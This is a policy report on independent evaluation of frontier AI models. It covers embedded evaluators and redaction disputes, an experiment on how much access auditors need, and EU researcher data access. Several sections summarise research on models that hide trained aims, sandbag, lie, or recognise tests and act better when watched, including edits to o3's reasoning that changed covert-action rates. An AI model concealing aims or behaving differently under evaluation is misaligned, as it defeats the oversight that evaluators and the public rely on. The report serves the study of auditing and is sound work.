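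Good tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows, limited connections and unaffordable benchmarks to developers granting access voluntarily, and said that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

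Conditions vary a good deal between evaluators. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, in which outside teams applied their own methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and then approved what it could disclose. So a few trusted evaluators already had deep access before the breach.

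Researchers without an invitation may break the rules simply by testing a public product. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises the review in which Longpre and colleagues reported account suspensions. None of the seven leading developers reviewed offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Many prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, some paid researchers for finding security flaws, but few encouraged safety research or protected the people who did it. For example, companies' policies did not let researchers try to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security.

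The reviewers proposed that developers adopt a safe harbour for good-faith testing. They modelled it on software security, where many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who report flaws responsibly, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. A safe harbour requires little of a developer and doesn't require anyone to select the researchers in advance, so it could help far more people than an invitation to a company's offices. Its value depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, because a critic still has reason to worry if the company decides.

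A safe harbour would not have helped anyone investigate the Hugging Face breach, because it protects people who test what they can already reach but does not give them access to a developer's records. The review also describes policies as of early 2025, and companies can rewrite their terms at any time. The clearest change since then is that the largest developers now let invited evaluators see models during training and talk to staff. METR has a desk at Anthropic, for example, but that does not help a university researcher who fears losing an account. States have also begun to pass laws on audits and on licensing evaluators.

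### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same on 12 September. Evaluators mostly welcomed the idea but wanted the details settled, ideally by law, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research said an embedded evaluator could check, for example, whether a model has ever tried to undermine the training meant to make it behave as intended. A company should be able to answer that question, but at present the public has to trust it to look carefully and report truthfully.

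More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They also said an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. They wanted companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

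On the same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first choice, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

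A fixed fee would satisfy the letter's rule on payment because it would not depend on the findings, but a firm that hopes to renew a large contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Whether Accenture meets the rule on other business depends on how much of its work for other clients involves Anthropic's models. A month later, Anthropic set its own standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluation practice built on a billion-dollar commitment from one developer could struggle to meet that standard.

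In that October update, Anthropic also named METR and SecureBio as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. METR is less dependent on developers' money than most evaluators could afford to be. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

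On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo are working at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful results), setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

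Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the assessment needs. An employee can follow an unexpected lead into a neighbouring system, but an assessor with a list of approved resources has to ask first. METR's experience in August shows that the answer to such a request can matter a great deal.

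### The dispute over publication

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement but kept the right to redact non-public information. If Anthropic uses this right, METR may disclose that it did so and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted information.

The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

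The access still gave outsiders information they could not have learned otherwise. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early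 warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. They changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the draft, and Anthropic redacted nothing. The likely reason for the lack of redactions is that these reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen extensive other data and so had learned more that the company would want to remove.

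| Engagement | What the evaluators could examine | The developer's power over publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board and staff, but not the main model | Redact non-public information | OpenAI limited quotations and removed some details |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing |
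| METR at Anthropic, published November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, with no veto | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Request redaction of confidential information; decline to confirm what staff say | Apollo will publish two reports |

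Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish something important that an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and its staff from misquotation, but it also lets OpenAI prevent Apollo from publishing an accurate remark when Apollo has no other evidence for it. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

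Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had argued in September, in a personal capacity, that safety standards cannot rest on judgements that outsiders cannot inspect (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A trusted intermediary is enough when the method is settled, as when an accountant confirms a bank balance. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so two competent evaluators could see the same evidence and disagree. METR says that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Readers who see only METR's conclusion cannot tell whether they would have reached a different one.

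### Whether developers should choose their critics

Developers can defend voluntary access as fast, deep and secure, and these cases give some support to each claim. METR published its findings on the breach 28 days after reaching an agreement with OpenAI, whereas the first mandatory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. METR's investigators also read the agents' private reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, which no test of a public product could have replaced.

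The security argument is also serious, because every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A developer has good reason to limit the number of evaluators and to want ones who can protect what they learn.

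None of this requires the developer to choose the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears, so independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It warns that evaluation could come to serve developers' purposes. The evidence that developers have picked lenient critics is weak so far, since METR has published conclusions that went against both companies' interests. But METR's account of its drafting shows that even a well-funded evaluator that refuses fees considers whether it will be invited back.

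The choice of evaluators also affects which subjects are examined. The six organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named work mainly on dangerous capabilities, model misbehaviour and safeguards. Nobody has announced an embedded evaluator for medical advice, which the Mount Sinai group could study only through the public website. OpenAI has also given its four assessors mostly different subjects, which avoids duplication but leaves them few chances to catch each other's mistakes.

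A government could keep most of the advantages of embedding while setting the terms itself. It could appoint METR to investigate a breach, embed the same three people, and allow redactions that protect security. The investigators could then insist on the missing transcripts and ask about OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could not respond to a harsh report by declining to invite them again. Air accident investigators in the United States already work this way, without needing an airline's consent. The government would have to find people with the right skills quickly, and it might choose badly or protect companies it favours. It would also need legal authority over the records, and a company can challenge that authority in court.

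## An experiment on how much access, data and compute an auditor needs

A law that gives evaluators a right of access to models has to specify how much. Developers resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and private information. If an evaluator could reach the same conclusion by asking the model more questions, a compute grant might replace an access mandate and cause less conflict. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford reported an experiment on how far extra data or compute can make up for a lack of access.

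### How the experiment works

In a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell how well the auditor did. Goyal and colleagues instead simulated auditors on models for which they already had the answers. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that takes the information an auditor would have and outputs a verdict. The method has five main steps:

1. Choose an audit question, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a way to score the verdicts.
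2. Collect examples with known answers and train the probe on some of them.
3. Score the probe on the remaining examples.
4. Repeat this for many combinations of access, data and compute, trying several versions of the probe each time and keeping the best.
5. Connect the combinations that score equally well, like points of equal height on a map.

If one of these lines connects a combination of much data and little access to a combination of little data and much access, the auditor can substitute data for access and vice versa. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, extra access does not improve the audit.

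At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the numerical score behind that output or, for a language model, the probabilities of the words in its reply. Higher levels add hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and working backward. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output. Data means the number of questions the auditor can ask or answers it can study. Compute means the size of the probe, counted in parameters (its weights).

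Two of the three tasks are scored by AUROC. In lie detection, this is the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An auditor who guesses scores 0.5, and one who ranks every lie above every honest reply scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies would have an AUROC of about 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, only about one in 54 of its flags would be correct.

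### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between the shares of two groups of people that get a "yes" from the model. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) on invented data, and adjusted the training so that some had large gaps and others small ones. The probe received 4 to 100 questions with a model's answers, and had to estimate the gap for models that were not in its training data.

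Full access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where 0.01 is one percentage point of the gap. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of questions. More questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

Access matters little here because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs. An auditor could even estimate it without a probe, by querying the model about 50 people from each group and subtracting one approval rate from the other. The standard error of that estimate is at most ten percentage points, and it falls to at most one point with 5,000 people from each group. An auditor who suspects a hiring system of discrimination therefore mainly needs permission to submit thousands of realistic applications, and the money to do so.

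### Catching substituted answers

The second task involved a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor asks a bank's model about a loan applicant whom the model would refuse, and the bank returns the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each question, they looked for a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and returned the model's response to that input instead.

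A probe that received only the predictions scored about 0.50 however much data or compute it had, because a "yes" looks the same whether it belongs to this applicant or another one. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, adding the score behind the answer raised the probe's result by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, perhaps because the first layer retains more information about the original input. With all of these, the probe averaged about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with a single question per model, who could do little better than guess. Beyond about 100 questions per model, more data made little difference.

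The figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignored confidence, the false answers had scores unusually close to zero, so access to the score was enough for nearly perfect detection.

They also depend on the developer handing over the true activations for the substituted input. A developer willing to fake an answer might fake those too, though Goyal and colleagues point out that many layers are harder to fake than one answer. An auditor who can run the model independently has a simpler check: asking it the same question and comparing the answers. For detecting this kind of fraud, control over the machine that runs the model may be more useful than activations supplied by the developer.

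### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with published weights and between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training conversations, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. An instruction hidden from the user directs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one lie, Llama replied that Bishkek was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

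An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. The auditor that scored 0.90 also had access to word probabilities, which count as grey-box access. An auditor with only the text of the replies scored 0.86.

The averages conceal large differences between the models. These are the results for the largest probe:

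| Model | 3,000 conversations, text only | 3,000, with word probabilities | 100, with one hidden layer | 3,000, with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

For Qwen, 100 conversations with access to a hidden layer were far better than 3,000 without it. The two were about equal for Gemma, and the 3,000 conversations did better for Mistral. The average favours access mainly because of Qwen. A regulator that set its access rules after testing only Mistral might conclude that more data can replace access to a hidden layer, which was not true for Qwen.

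Each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average. The probe used each layer's values averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, so it did not need the weights or even the full activations. This is useful in negotiations, because a developer would reveal much less by supplying those numbers than by letting an outsider inspect the whole model. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations.

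### Why the lie detector failed on new lies

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question from a user who says they intend harm. In another, it gives such a user a different multiple-choice answer than it normally does. In the third, it describes its character in the opposite way from usual. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

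Increasing the number of conversations of the familiar kind from 100 to 3,000 slightly lowered the average score on new lies for probes with hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028, although the score rose in four of the 11 pairings of a model with a set of new lies. Using a larger probe raised the score slightly, by 0.030 on average.

The likely explanation also weakens the case for hidden layers in the original task. Goyal and colleagues computed the activations from the whole conversation, including the instruction to deceive, and they acknowledge that a probe may have learned to recognise traces of that instruction instead of signs of lying. In the cases that worry auditors most, nobody instructs the model to lie, so the 0.98 probably overstates how much a hidden layer would help in a real investigation. Auditors need examples of the kind of lie they are looking for, and adding thousands of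 examples of another kind is a poor substitute.

### What the simulated auditors leave out

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and three hidden layers, and learned from synthetic data. The probes trained on more than 1,000 such models with known answers, whereas someone auditing a company usually has one model and doesn't know the answers in advance. The four language models are much more realistic, but developers' most capable models may be harder to interpret. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the auditor's performance. However, a better method might score higher with the same resources.

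The word "compute" could easily mislead policymakers, because in this experiment it means the size of the probe. The largest probe for lie detection had 30,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The finding that more compute rarely helps therefore doesn't apply to the cost of running a large model thousands of times. A compute grant usually pays for such runs, so its closest equivalent in the experiment is data. If that comparison holds, grants would help a great deal with fairness and moderately with lies, but hardly at all with substituted answers when the auditor sees only predictions.

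### Games with hidden flaws

Researchers have also tested human auditors with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a well-known 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API (an interface for sending questions to a model) failed.

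That result is evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and the comparison does not separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data. A team that can search the training data may find the cause of a flaw without examining the model's activations.

In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the most successful tool. With that tool, another AI model wrote varied openings, which the investigated model continued as raw text outside the usual chat format. White-box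 tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confessing.

The text-continuation tool counts as black-box, but it works by switching off the chat format, which users of a public chatbot cannot do. A developer could let evaluators do so with little risk to its secrets, and the results suggest this may help them more than many kinds of internal access.

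White-box tools may be most useful when a model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely, and some gave no explanation. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved predictions of the model's decisions by three to five percentage points, and most other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

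These results may understate the value of internal access. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the training had damaged their general abilities, with scores for ordinary conversation at about 86% of the original model's. After gentler retraining, one white-box tool improved most on the models that had recovered the most ability. A tool that fails on a damaged test model might therefore work on an intact one.

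Extensive access does not guarantee a successful audit either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors from the UK AI Security Institute and a partner organisation had extensive access but could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. Extra test runs do not solve the problem, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. An auditor could get a very precise estimate of how the model behaves during tests and still learn little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

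Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, bases its argument on this problem. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access cannot run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

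An auditor needs more than a model's written reasoning, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it brought up the subject unprompted less often, 2.3% of the time compared with 11%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. More recently, Anthropic has reported that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of tests and does not always express it, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

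In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way. Anthropic's staff were able to suppress an internal pattern associated with tests, and when they did, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes Anthropic's report on both results and guesses that Apollo did not have white-box access.

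Apollo recommends that outside evaluators get access to a model's full reasoning, its activations and versions with weaker safeguards, and that they be able to fine-tune it. If a developer has a tool for suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo says outsiders should be able to use an equivalent. More generally, it wants evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, except where the developer can show that they don't need it. Even governments currently get uneven access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

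Apollo evaluates models for deception, so it would benefit from these rules. The evidence for some of its requests is stronger than for others, and it is weakest for the hope that activations will reveal when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods on its activations, without giving the methods any information about what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

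Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had somewhat more success in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A probe distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations in all six open-weight models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its readings barely matched what the models wrote about being tested. The probe may also have picked up differences between benchmark questions and everyday chat that exist whether or not the model draws any conclusion from them.

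Changing a model and observing what happens gives more direct evidence than trying to read its state, as the o3 and Opus 4.6 experiments show. But strong interventions can break a model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their interventions made the model return empty answers at some settings. An evaluator who suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested should therefore also make an unrelated change of similar strength as a control, to check that any misbehaviour is not just a result of damage.

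### Matching the remedy to the question

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Their results and the studies of hidden behaviour suggest the following combinations.

| Audit question | What the auditor needs most | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Thousands of representative questions | Compute grants or credits, higher usage limits and a safe harbour |
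| Did the developer return the model's real answers? | Internal values, or the ability to run the model independently | An access mandate, with the model in a secure facility |
| Is the model lying? | Varied examples of relevant lies, with word probabilities or one hidden layer | A narrow access mandate and publicly funded test data |
| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Training data and control over the format of prompts | An access mandate that covers records as well as the model |
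| Does the model behave differently in tests? | The ability to edit its reasoning and suppress test recognition | An access mandate that gives outsiders the same tools as the developer's staff |

A developer that wants to protect its secrets might offer credits instead of internal access. A regulator could reasonably accept this for a fairness audit, but not for an audit meant to detect substituted answers, because the simulated auditor did no better than chance at that task however many predictions it had.

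Regulators might also consider a staged rule, under which evaluators begin with black-box tests and get deeper access only if they find something suspicious. This would spare most developers the intrusion, and would work for fairness audits. It would work badly for a model that recognises tests, because the model could behave well in the first stage and evaluators would never reach the second. Evaluators checking for this behaviour would need a right to deeper access even when the first tests find nothing wrong.

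## Researcher access to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. This data includes posts, advertisements and records of what users clicked on, but the article doesn't give anyone a right to test an AI model. It is still the nearest thing to a working access mandate, because a regulator decides on requests for internal data and companies must comply with its decisions.

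Researchers used to depend on tools that platforms offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. About 25 services had this status by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health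 or children.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the service. Most research needs a program to collect this data, for example when a study covers a million posts. Researchers, including those who work for non-profits, can apply directly to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. Under the European Commission's guidance (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and take only what their research needs.

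Article 40(4) covers internal data, and the procedure is longer:

1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints to enforce the act. The application names the data, explains why the research needs them and describes how the researcher will protect them.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the researcher. For most platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to it directly or go through their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
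3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request and sets the conditions of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need.
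5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

A platform cannot refuse a researcher's data request on the grounds that it expects a hostile study or thinks the method is poor. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria for the researcher, including affiliation with a research organisation and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

The public-data rule has applied since 2023. The internal-data rule could not work until the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements a law. The Commission adopted the act on 2 July 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*), and it took effect on 29 October 2025. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, had submitted a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections in February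 2024, on the day the internal-data rule was supposed to start. The procedure opened 20 months later, more than a year after those elections.

### No approvals by September 2026

In the first week of the new procedure, AlgorithmWatch applied again for data, this time on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit a website after a search and how many stop at the summary, which only Google can count.

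Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch's own page describes only a request. Weller said on 16 September that regulators had approved no applications. If she is right, nobody could have published a study based on vetted access by then, almost a year after the procedure opened.

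Under the delegated act's deadlines, the whole process should take at most 175 working days, with an answer on the application after about four months, according to an analysis in Tech Policy Press. The process for an application submitted in the first week should therefore have ended by mid-July 2026. Regulators send questions back to applicants over several rounds, which may explain some of the delay.

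Some applicants got a quicker answer, but it was a rejection. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected request so that others can learn from it, and invite researchers to take a survey about the procedure.

The Digital Services Act requires applicants to show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate to their research, even though they have never seen the data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, warns that researchers may not know enough to specify exactly what they need, and that regulators could then refuse their requests on grounds of privacy or confidentiality. It proposes a minimum list of data that every platform would have to supply.

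The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. The catalogues do not have to be complete, though applicants may ask for data missing from them. Weller called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting the word to mean anonymised totals in ready-made datasets.

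METR's investigators could ask OpenAI for more records when they saw what was missing. EDMO, a European observatory of digital media that began a trial of the vetting process in 2023, concluded that researchers need a way to update their applications.

### Public data and the fine against X

Researchers have had more experience with public data, and their success in getting it varies widely by company. Bruns, in notes on another conference talk, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. Platforms report such numbers to the EU, and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin runs an independent tracker. The tracker relies on volunteered accounts, so it may attract researchers with complaints. But the quality of the applicants alone can't easily explain such a large difference between two companies under the same law.

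*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that platforms choose which formats, types of account and historical records approved researchers receive, so the data differ from what ordinary users see. Researchers also complained of unexplained rejections and of delays lasting weeks or months. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard to obtain, despite TikTok's approval rate.

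The Commission issued its first final decision on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million for three breaches, which concerned researchers' access to data, X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* summarises the Commission's view that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X had filled its application process with obstacles. X had 90 working days to deal with the access problem.

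The decision established that a platform can break the law by making access impractical, even if it has an application form. It came almost two years after the formal investigation began. The Commission has since imposed larger fines on two Chinese shopping sites, AliExpress and Temu. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines under the act at €870 million, with those two sites accounting for 86%. X's €120 million makes up the rest, so neither Meta nor TikTok had been fined under the act by early December 2026.

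Researchers can also go to court. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that a German court ordered X to share data with researchers and that X contested the order. Such a ruling could matter a lot to a small group, which would not have to wait for the Commission to act. But Peers writes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can themselves enforce the act against a platform. Companies have so far had little success challenging the designation as very large services that brings them under Article 40. The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando and Amazon, and both have appealed.

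### Which critics can use the law

The Commission's count of 49 applications does not show how many came from small organisations or from outside the EU. The eligibility rules give some idea of who can apply.

| Less-resourced party | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| University group | Yes | Yes, if it can meet the security requirements |
| Charity | Yes, for research on systemic risks | Only if it counts as a research organisation |
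| Journalist | Only as a researcher on systemic risks | Only through a research organisation |
| Small firm | No, if it has a commercial interest | No, if it has a commercial interest |
| Affected community | Only through a researcher | Only through a research organisation |
| Institute outside the EU | Yes, for risks in the EU | Yes, for risks in the EU |

As the last row shows, researchers don't need an address in the EU, which many laws of this kind would have required. But their research must concern risks in Europe. An institute in Kenya could use the law to study how TikTok affects German voters, but not how it affects Kenyan ones. British researchers have the same problem. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers work in the United Kingdom, and Article 40 gives researchers no right to data for that purpose.

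Paperwork probably excludes more people than the eligibility rules do. According to Weller, applicants for internal data need a data management plan, a formal privacy risk assessment, and safeguards that meet the international information security standards ISO 27001 and 27002. They also need a separate application for each platform. A large university has lawyers and a data protection officer who have done much of this before, while a charity with three employees would have to hire them.

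*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a vicious circle in which funders often want proof that researchers have the data before awarding a grant, but researchers without a grant lack the time and legal help to apply for the data. Article 40 provides no money to solve this problem. GESIS now advises applicants, which should help, but they still need money for a secure server.

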